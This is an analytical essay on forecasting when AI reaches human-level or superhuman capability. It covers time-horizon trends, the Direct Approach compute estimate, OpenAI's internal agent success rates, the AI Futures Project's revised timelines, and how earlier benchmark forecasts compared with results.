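*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky 2025) describes how the people AI systems are compared with have changed. Older benchmarks compared specialised systems with the general population on tasks most people find easy, such as recognising an object in a picture. Prominent benchmarks now compare general-purpose systems with experts, including on science questions that take experts hours even with Google. A system that would have counted as human level on the older tests can fall well short on the newer ones.

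Suppose that average adults score 35% on a science test, specialists 65%, and a team of specialists from several fields 90%. If a model's odds of a right answer triple every year, it will pass the specialists about 14 months after it passes the average adult, and the team about 17 months after that. Any of the three dates could be reported as the date AI reached human level.

Some definitions of human level implicitly compare AI with a team of people, because they require one system to match the experts in every field, which no single person could do.

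The definition also has to specify how many skills must reach the threshold, because models' abilities are uneven. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that leading models perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The survey's 2047 date is for machines that are better than people at every task, so it depends on the machines' weakest skill. Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance on most economically valuable work, which AI could achieve much earlier.

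### Choosing a task length and a success rate

A time-horizon threshold is based on how long a skilled newcomer takes to complete a task, rather than on a human score. The forecaster still has to choose the task length and the success rate the model must reach.

If models can complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, tasks that take a working month are about two doublings away, and tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) are between five and six away. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus defends the longer standard, pointing out that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

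Requiring higher reliability can delay the forecast date for human-level AI more than requiring longer tasks. On Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve, the 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 95% horizon is about 7.3 doublings shorter. If later models' curves had the same slope, raising the required success rate from 50% to 95% would therefore add more delay than moving from week-long to year-long tasks.

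Thresholds of this length are also based on few measurements of how long people take. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the times for the others.

### Text that a judge can't tell from a person's

A forecaster can also derive a threshold from the loss curve. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI developed this idea in 2023 as the *Direct Approach*. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (Barnett, 2023) uses scientific papers as the example. If a skilled judge can't tell a model's papers from scientists' papers, the model must be competent at writing them, because any defect would let the judge tell them apart.

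The calculation has five steps. The numbers here use the published Chinchilla formula.

1. Find the part of the loss above the floor. If the floor is the true unpredictability of human text, the rest measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real ones. (Statisticians call this difference the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*.) For Chinchilla it is about 0.247 per token.
2. Work out how much text an ideal judge would need. Each token of human text moves the logarithm of the judge's odds towards the right answer by 0.247 on average. The judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence either way, when the logarithm reaches 2.2 in one direction. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average movement is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. Dividing by 0.247 gives about 7 tokens.
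3. Allow for human judges, who need more text. Barnett multiplies the ideal judge's figure by a *slowdown factor*. With a factor of 50, a person would need about 360 tokens, or 250 words, to recognise Chinchilla's writing.
4. Choose the length over which the model must escape detection. Barnett suggests the length of a scientific paper, 3,000 to 10,000 words. A paper of 5,000 words has about 7,000 tokens. With a slowdown factor of 50, an ideal judge would have to need 140 tokens, so the loss can be at most 1.76/140, or 0.0126, above the floor. That is about a twentieth of Chinchilla's figure.
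5. Use the scaling law to find the compute. If model size and data grow by the same factor, reaching 0.0126 takes about 3 × 10³² FLOP, some 500 million times Chinchilla's compute.

The table repeats the calculation for a 5,000-word paper, using different slowdown factors. The last column uses Epoch AI's correction of the Chinchilla formula.

| Slowdown factor | Loss allowed above the floor | Compute, published formula | Compute, corrected formula |
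|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 7 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 50 | 0.0126 | 3 × 10³² FLOP | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.025 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor when Barnett wrote. He proposed experiments to measure it and suggested choosing a value in the meantime by judging how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thought it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a factor between 10 and 50. The compute estimate differs by a factor of about 60,000 between the ends of that range. Barnett's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable upper limit.

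The corrected formula lowers the Direct Approach's compute requirement by a factor of about 160 to 2,600, even though it makes a fixed loss of 1.83 much harder to reach. The approach depends only on how far the loss is above its floor, and under the corrected formula that distance shrinks faster as models grow.

The floor is also the method's weakest assumption. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the fitted floor is only the lowest loss that one design can reach with one kind of training and data. Barnett replied that for a flexible enough family of models, the floor should match the unpredictability of the text itself. He conceded that real models probably wouldn't reach that level, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once.

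This concession matters because even a small permanent error would invalidate the method. If 0.05 of the fitted floor were a flaw that scaling can't remove, an ideal judge would never need more than about 35 tokens to recognise the model's writing. With a slowdown factor of 50, a person would need at most about 1,250 words, however much compute went into training. The formula would predict success at the length of a paper, but the model would never achieve it.

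The commenter also argued that losses on web text may not carry over to scientific papers. Important papers go beyond earlier work, the commenter added, so matching typical papers might only require restating known ideas. Barnett mostly agreed with the criticisms but thought none of them devastating. He wanted to improve on *Bio Anchors*, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with the human brain and whose compute estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the Direct Approach as an alternative, but it does not make the estimate reliable.

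The commenter also objects that a low loss may have little to do with human ability, because people are worse than language models at predicting the next token. This objection is weaker, since the Direct Approach compares a model's text with the text people write and doesn't use people's skill at guessing tokens.

Even if every assumption holds, the method gives only an upper limit on the compute needed, because a model can do better science than people and still be easy to recognise by its style. Reasoning training also makes models more capable without necessarily making their text more like people's, so the limit may be far too high. Barnett himself thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

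### Success on AI companies' own research

Developers can measure performance on real work by checking how often their staff's requests to AI agents succeed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents' success rate on research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%.

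Success rates varied widely by type of work. The rates for answering questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the data.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
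| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

In broader categories, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An agent could therefore pass a 70% threshold in some parts of a researcher's job while failing most of the time in others.

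OpenAI warned that part of the increase may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If the rates in the table applied to tasks of every length, moving a fifth of all tasks from writing code for running models to monitoring would raise the average by about 11 points, even if the models did not improve. That is nearly half of the 23-point rise on the shorter tasks.

Results also depend on how researchers judge success. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out those that were uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

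That report also found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

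Another possible threshold is whether researchers would rather work with a model than with an extra colleague. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Because agents are fast and a researcher can run several at once, they can be more useful than an extra colleague even if they can't replace one.

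### How far benchmarks overstate real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it shows no growth rate. Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

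These ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours. Naam converted these from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, and nobody measured them directly. An error of three points, about half the width of a typical 90% interval, would lower a ratio of 33 to 22 or raise it to 50, which is a large uncertainty but would not eliminate the gap.

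Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. As a rough check on how much such adjustments matter, a logistic curve through OpenAI's two published October rates, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes without any adjustment. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would rise to 26 minutes, and if a fifth were, to 44 minutes. Even if half were impossible, it would be about four and a half hours, still only half of the benchmark estimate, so faulty tasks alone can't plausibly explain the gap.

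Differences in which people AI is compared with explain more of the gap. On METR's own software, newcomers were 5 to 18 times slower than experienced staff. If the companies' estimates refer to experienced staff and the benchmark times to newcomers, adjusting for this difference shrinks the ratios of 33 and 41 to about two to eight. The remainder could reflect the messiness of real work, errors in the index conversion, or faulty tasks. Whether this counts as AI falling short of human level depends on whether the standard is a new contractor or an experienced researcher.

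### Level and growth rate

Those who take benchmark trends more seriously can reply that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap. Naam acknowledges that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's data also showed that the growth rate is easier to measure than the level. thezvi gives more weight to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and says that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away.

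This reply assumes that performance on real work grows as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam disputes that assumption, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon. Fitting the same logistic curve to OpenAI's March and October rates suggests why the two sides disagree.

| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
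| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown almost fourfold in those seven months, but in this rough fit it grew by less than a third. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, much closer to METR's pace. Success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length, so the length at which agents succeed reliably grew little.

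The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending a curve fitted to tasks of two hours or more down to 15-minute tasks. Still, the choice of success rate affects how long the gap would take to close. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, about two years at the 5-month doubling time and about eight years at the 19-month one.

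The reply is right that the growth rate matters more than the level, but a forecast about real work needs the growth rate on real work, at the reliability its users require. That rate is hard to measure because the tasks researchers delegate to agents change over time. The data understate progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as models improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to choose tasks that suit agents. Companies could avoid both errors by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks.

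## Working out the date and how far small errors move it

With a current level, a growth rate and a target, a forecaster can work out a date in one line. For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace:

date = date of the current level + doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target task length and the current one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The target is a work-year, about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach it in about 20 months, in May 2028. At the seven months METR first measured, it would take 39 months, until December 2029.

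The forecast counts forward from the date the measured model was released, not from the date of the calculation. Counting from November 2026, when METR published its results, would make the forecast date two months too late.

### Errors in the level and in the rate

If the current level is wrong, the forecast is off by a fixed number of doublings. Naam estimates that benchmarks put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at 33 times what it is on real work. The same error in the 40-hour figure would add five doublings, or 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. Using 7 months instead of 3.6 adds 19 months here, so a twofold error in the rate matters about as much as a 33-fold error in the level.

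The balance depends on how far away the target is.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months | Added if the level is 33 times too high | Added if the doubling time is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 18 months | 7 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 18 months | 19 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 18 months | 30 months |

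A forecaster should therefore put most effort into measuring the level when the target is near, and the rate when it is distant. Ordinary measurement error also matters. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

The rate may also change before the target is reached. *METR Time Horizons* outlined a scenario in which the faster pace lasts for a while and the seven-month doubling time then returns. If that happened a year after Astra's release, the first 12 months would bring 3.3 doublings and the remaining 2.3 would take another 16 months, for a total of 28 months.

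Dates from this formula move a lot when new data arrive. When METR published its first trend in 2025, many readers took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would come within five years. Second Thoughts objected in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that the study gave little evidence about such AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. With the time horizon then at 50 minutes and doubling every seven months, a work-year was 11.2 doublings away and the date fell in the second half of 2031. The late-2026 numbers put it more than three years earlier.

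### Targets set in compute

Some forecasts have a target in effective compute, where the growth in training compute and the gain from better algorithms multiply:

years = log(target / current) / log(compute growth × algorithmic gain)

This example assumes a target of 1,000 times the current level. It also assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, the midpoint of Sarma and colleagues' estimate of fourfold to sixfold. The algorithmic gain is much less certain. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year and growth in compute itself at three to four times, which leaves roughly threefold for algorithms. Epoch AI's full range for the algorithmic gain runs from 1 (no gain) to 50 times a year. The table includes two more values from within that range.

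| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 times | 4.29 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 2.55 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 2.03 |
| 16 times | 80 times | 1.58 |
| 50 times | 250 times | 1.25 |

Uncertainty about algorithms moves the date by three years, much more than uncertainty about compute does. With a threefold algorithmic gain, the wait is 2.8 years if compute grows fourfold a year and 2.4 years if it grows sixfold.

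That holds only while compute keeps growing. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow after 2030, because continuing it would cost trillions of dollars. If compute stopped growing, a threefold algorithmic gain alone would take 6.3 years to reach the target.

### Doublings that get shorter

If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, n doublings take:

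T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With T at 3.6 months and each doubling 10% shorter than the last (r = 0.9), the 5.6 doublings to a work-year take 16 months instead of 20. But the formula then also predicts an unlimited time horizon in September 2029, because infinitely many doublings take only 36 months. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the work-year would be 26 months away and the formula would never predict an unlimited horizon.

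This assumes that each doubling makes the next one easier by the same proportion, indefinitely. There is hardly any data from which to estimate the 10%, and the distant part of the forecast depends almost entirely on it. The horizon becomes unlimited after 72 months if the figure is 5%, and after 18 months if it is 20%.

If each doubling is assumed to take 10% less time than the last, the forecast date also depends little on the current horizon, so the data have little influence on it. If today's horizon were one second instead of 40 hours, a work-year horizon would be almost seven years away at a steady 3.6 months per doubling, but only 33 months away with the shortening doublings.

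titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, raised this problem in June 2025 against the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, had described month by month how AI might come to automate its own research and surpass people. One version of their model shortened each doubling by 10%, and titotal argued that neither theory nor the measurements justified the curve. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, conceded some errors in the model but defended the general shape. An AI that could do every task people can do would have an unlimited time horizon, and a plain exponential never gets there. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't say when or how sharply.

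### How the authors of AI 2027 revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since replaced that model. The new one has three stages: AI automates coding, then it automates *research taste* (the judgment of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing), and then AI progress speeds up further progress. The original version of this new model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the first stage would need, and a forecast of compute growth to estimate when it would happen.

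AI Futures Project (2026) defines two of its main milestones by what a company would give up. The leading company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

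| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Main input |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo) | trends, wargames and expert feedback |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 | smaller speed-ups from AI before full automation of coding |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) | a better model and more evidence |
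| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (both) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The rows don't all describe the same event, so the dates can't be subtracted from one another. The December 2025 move was still large. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The May 2031 date comes from 一色's Japanese trade-press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips, while the AI Futures Project stresses the smaller speed-ups. August's update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

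The November revision started from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

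They then estimated a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
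| Full model, restricted to futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different settings and keeps only the runs that match METR's figure. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would match. These are runs in which AI helped research unusually early, and they tend to continue quickly. But a match rate below 4% may also mean that the model has the wrong structure or that METR's figure is too high, and filtering allows for neither possibility. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

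The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on the same company's data and several use METR's estimate directly. Lifland and colleagues warn that their modelling, which they published in a hurry, may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion. They now put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65% if nobody deliberately slows development.

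### From doubled progress to superintelligence within a year

Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the same METR report with a shorter argument. It starts from the estimate that Anthropic's researchers must already be working about ten times as fast as before. Their work produces better models, which speed them up further, so the next improvement arrives sooner. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

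A figure like "within a year" can come from a simple series. If one step is the amount of progress that used to take a year, the next step takes six months at double speed. If each step doubles the pace again, the following steps take three months, six weeks and so on, and infinitely many steps fit into 12 months. The 12-month total depends on how much each step raises the pace.

| Change in pace after each step | Time for ten steps | Time for infinitely many |
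|---|---|---|
| falls by 10% | 101 months | never |
| none | 60 months | never |
| rises by 20% | 30 months | 36 months |
| rises by 50% | 18 months | 18 months |
| doubles | 12 months | 12 months |

A single measurement that progress has doubled gives a forecaster the length of the first step. To tell which row applies, the forecaster also needs to know how the pace is changing, which is much harder to measure.

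Cotra notes that ideas also get harder to find, which works against the acceleration. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this. The number of human staff can't suddenly grow faster, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at double the old pace, and it has to rise faster still for the compounding argument to hold.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and, in Mother Jones' account, says the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. A toy model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, also gives about a year, but only if better software can sustain the acceleration without faster growth in hardware, which is the main point in dispute.

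### The case from bottlenecks

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and then growing less comfortable with it. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more compute for this.

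The size of this effect depends on how labour and compute combine. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

According to Tadepalli, Greenblatt's modelling implies that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times the usual, with no extra help from AI. To double overall progress, AI and other causes would then need to contribute a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

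A second objection is that the reported gains in productivity are too large to believe. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or firing 98% of its researchers, to giving up its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In the formula, losing 30% of compute cuts research speed by 15%, which a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times would offset. Tadepalli calculates that this labour speed-up would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

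That figure probably understates the total effect of AI. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and was already useful for research, so the survey leaves out the gains researchers had already made by then. The survey also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher, though not by much. Combined with the 1.24 from experiment compute, the survey-based figure implies progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but below the interval for Anthropic's index.

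An estimate based on Anthropic's code falls between the survey and the staff's own reports. In July 2026 Kwa, a METR researcher, noted that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and nothing else sped up, a researcher's output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 1.77 times as fast. The gain in output could be nearer 2 if AI writes longer code for the same function, but help with other tasks would raise it. Kwa's second-quarter data predate the models that Anthropic's staff credited with a twelvefold gain.

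Compute also limits research less tightly when it keeps growing. Kwa estimates compute growth at threefold a year, which raises research input by about 1.6 times a year even without help from AI. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or either kind of compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in the result. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted this analysis.

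The last step is from automated AI research to superintelligence in general. Lifland and colleagues treat superintelligence as a further milestone of the same research. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines dispute this, because progress in other fields may need data that AI researchers can't produce on their own. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they aren't evidence for or against this step.

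Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal models were the decisive advantage, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind.

The objection about other fields seems the strongest, since it would hold even if all of METR's numbers were right. The other objections mostly imply a smaller acceleration, which can still bring the date forward by years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

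### Giving a distribution instead of a date

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can give each of them several values with probabilities, work out the date for every combination, and add up the results. Take the work-year target again, starting from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026. The probabilities here are only for illustration. The doubling time is 3.6 months with probability 45%, 5 months with 35% and 7 months with 20%. The current level is right with probability 50%, 6 times too high with 30% and 33 times too high with 20%. If the two errors are independent, the nine combinations are:

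| Current level | Doubling time 3.6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 months (22.5%) | 28 months (17.5%) | 40 months (10%) |
| 6 times too high | 30 months (13.5%) | 41 months (10.5%) | 58 months (6%) |
| 33 times too high | 38 months (9%) | 53 months (7%) | 75 months (4%) |

The most likely result, called the *mode*, is 20 months, or May 2028. The true date is equally likely to fall before or after the *median*, which is about 30 months, in early 2029. A few combinations lead to very long waits, which raise the average to 35 months. The chance of reaching the target before 2031 is 83%.

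The table still assumes the trend continues. If there is a 15% chance that it stops short of the target, every probability in the table is multiplied by 0.85. The median moves to 38 months, in late 2029, and the chance of reaching the target before 2031 falls to 71%. Real forecasts use thousands of random draws instead of nine cells, but the calculation is the same.

The two errors may also be linked. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If so, a large error in the level tends to come with slow growth on real work, and the corners of the table where both errors are small or both are large would deserve more weight. The median date might hardly change, but very early and very late dates would both become more likely.

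Confusing the mode with the median can make it look as if forecasters have changed their minds. *AI 2027* took its title from the mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 remained the most likely year. When the group later published new medians, several large news outlets compared them with the old mode and so exaggerated the delay, according to Longterm Wiki. In the example above, the same mistake would make an unchanged forecast look ten months later.

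## Checking forecasts against what happened

The forecasts of superintelligence can't be scored yet, but researchers have made many shorter-term forecasts whose deadlines have passed. These are better evidence than back-tests such as Owen's, because someone who runs a back-test can choose the method after seeing the results. Scoring forecasts means checking how far off the central estimates were and how often the actual results fell inside the stated ranges.

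### Mathematics and exam scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The table shows the combined forecasts for 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
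| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, Google's Minerva model raised the best score from about 7% to 50% in results released the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

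In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the distributions Steinhardt had registered a year earlier, close to the middle. Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. When Steinhardt checked his reasoning, he found that most of the improvements he had listed had happened, but he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

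The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament for 169 AI experts, other specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with strong track records). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected too little progress on AI, and that the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters' first forecasts for the MATH benchmark in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, which models passed a year early.

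### Predicting the scores of AI agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, back-tested six methods before using one to make real forecasts. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then converted it into a score with an S-curve. That measure was either general ability, estimated from several benchmarks as Ruan and colleagues had done, or the model's *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

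The study used 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to the older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for record-setting models, calculated so that large misses count more.

| Starting point | Directly to score | Through general ability | Through Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

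Release date combined with a measure of capability gave the most accurate forecasts, probably because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Some test periods were only two months long, though, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which uses release date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict benchmark scores, because almost every leading model had a public rating.

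In February 2025 they forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench is a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. An AI Digest survey had asked 421 people about the same three benchmarks and two others, so the two approaches can be compared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the survey medians and the results at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released.

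| Benchmark | Starting score | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On the two benchmarks scored in percentages, the trend method missed by 6 and 16 points, somewhat more than in its back-test. It did badly on RE-Bench, where it had data from only eight models, most of them from before reasoning training. It predicted that a score of 1 would most likely come in December 2026, which was about a year too late. The actual date fell within the method's 95% range, but that range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is weak evidence of accuracy.

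The survey respondents' ranges were reasonable for benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the 80% ranges included the result. Their forecasts were worse outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the 80% ranges included it. The median respondent also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

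### Forecasts of the time horizon

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought models could plausibly reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he therefore lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He now expected the horizon to double every 170 days.

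A 170-day doubling time turned out to be too slow. Starting from GPT-5's corrected horizon of 3 hours, it gives about 15 hours for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. By April 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability to just under 30%, slightly above where it began. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains one of his errors. He had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy to check automatically to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that they were about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such tasks and keep correcting its work until it passes them.

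Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, forecasting a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Astra's 40 hours is already at the 80th percentile of the first forecast, with months left in the year. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December, so the revised forecast may prove slightly too high.

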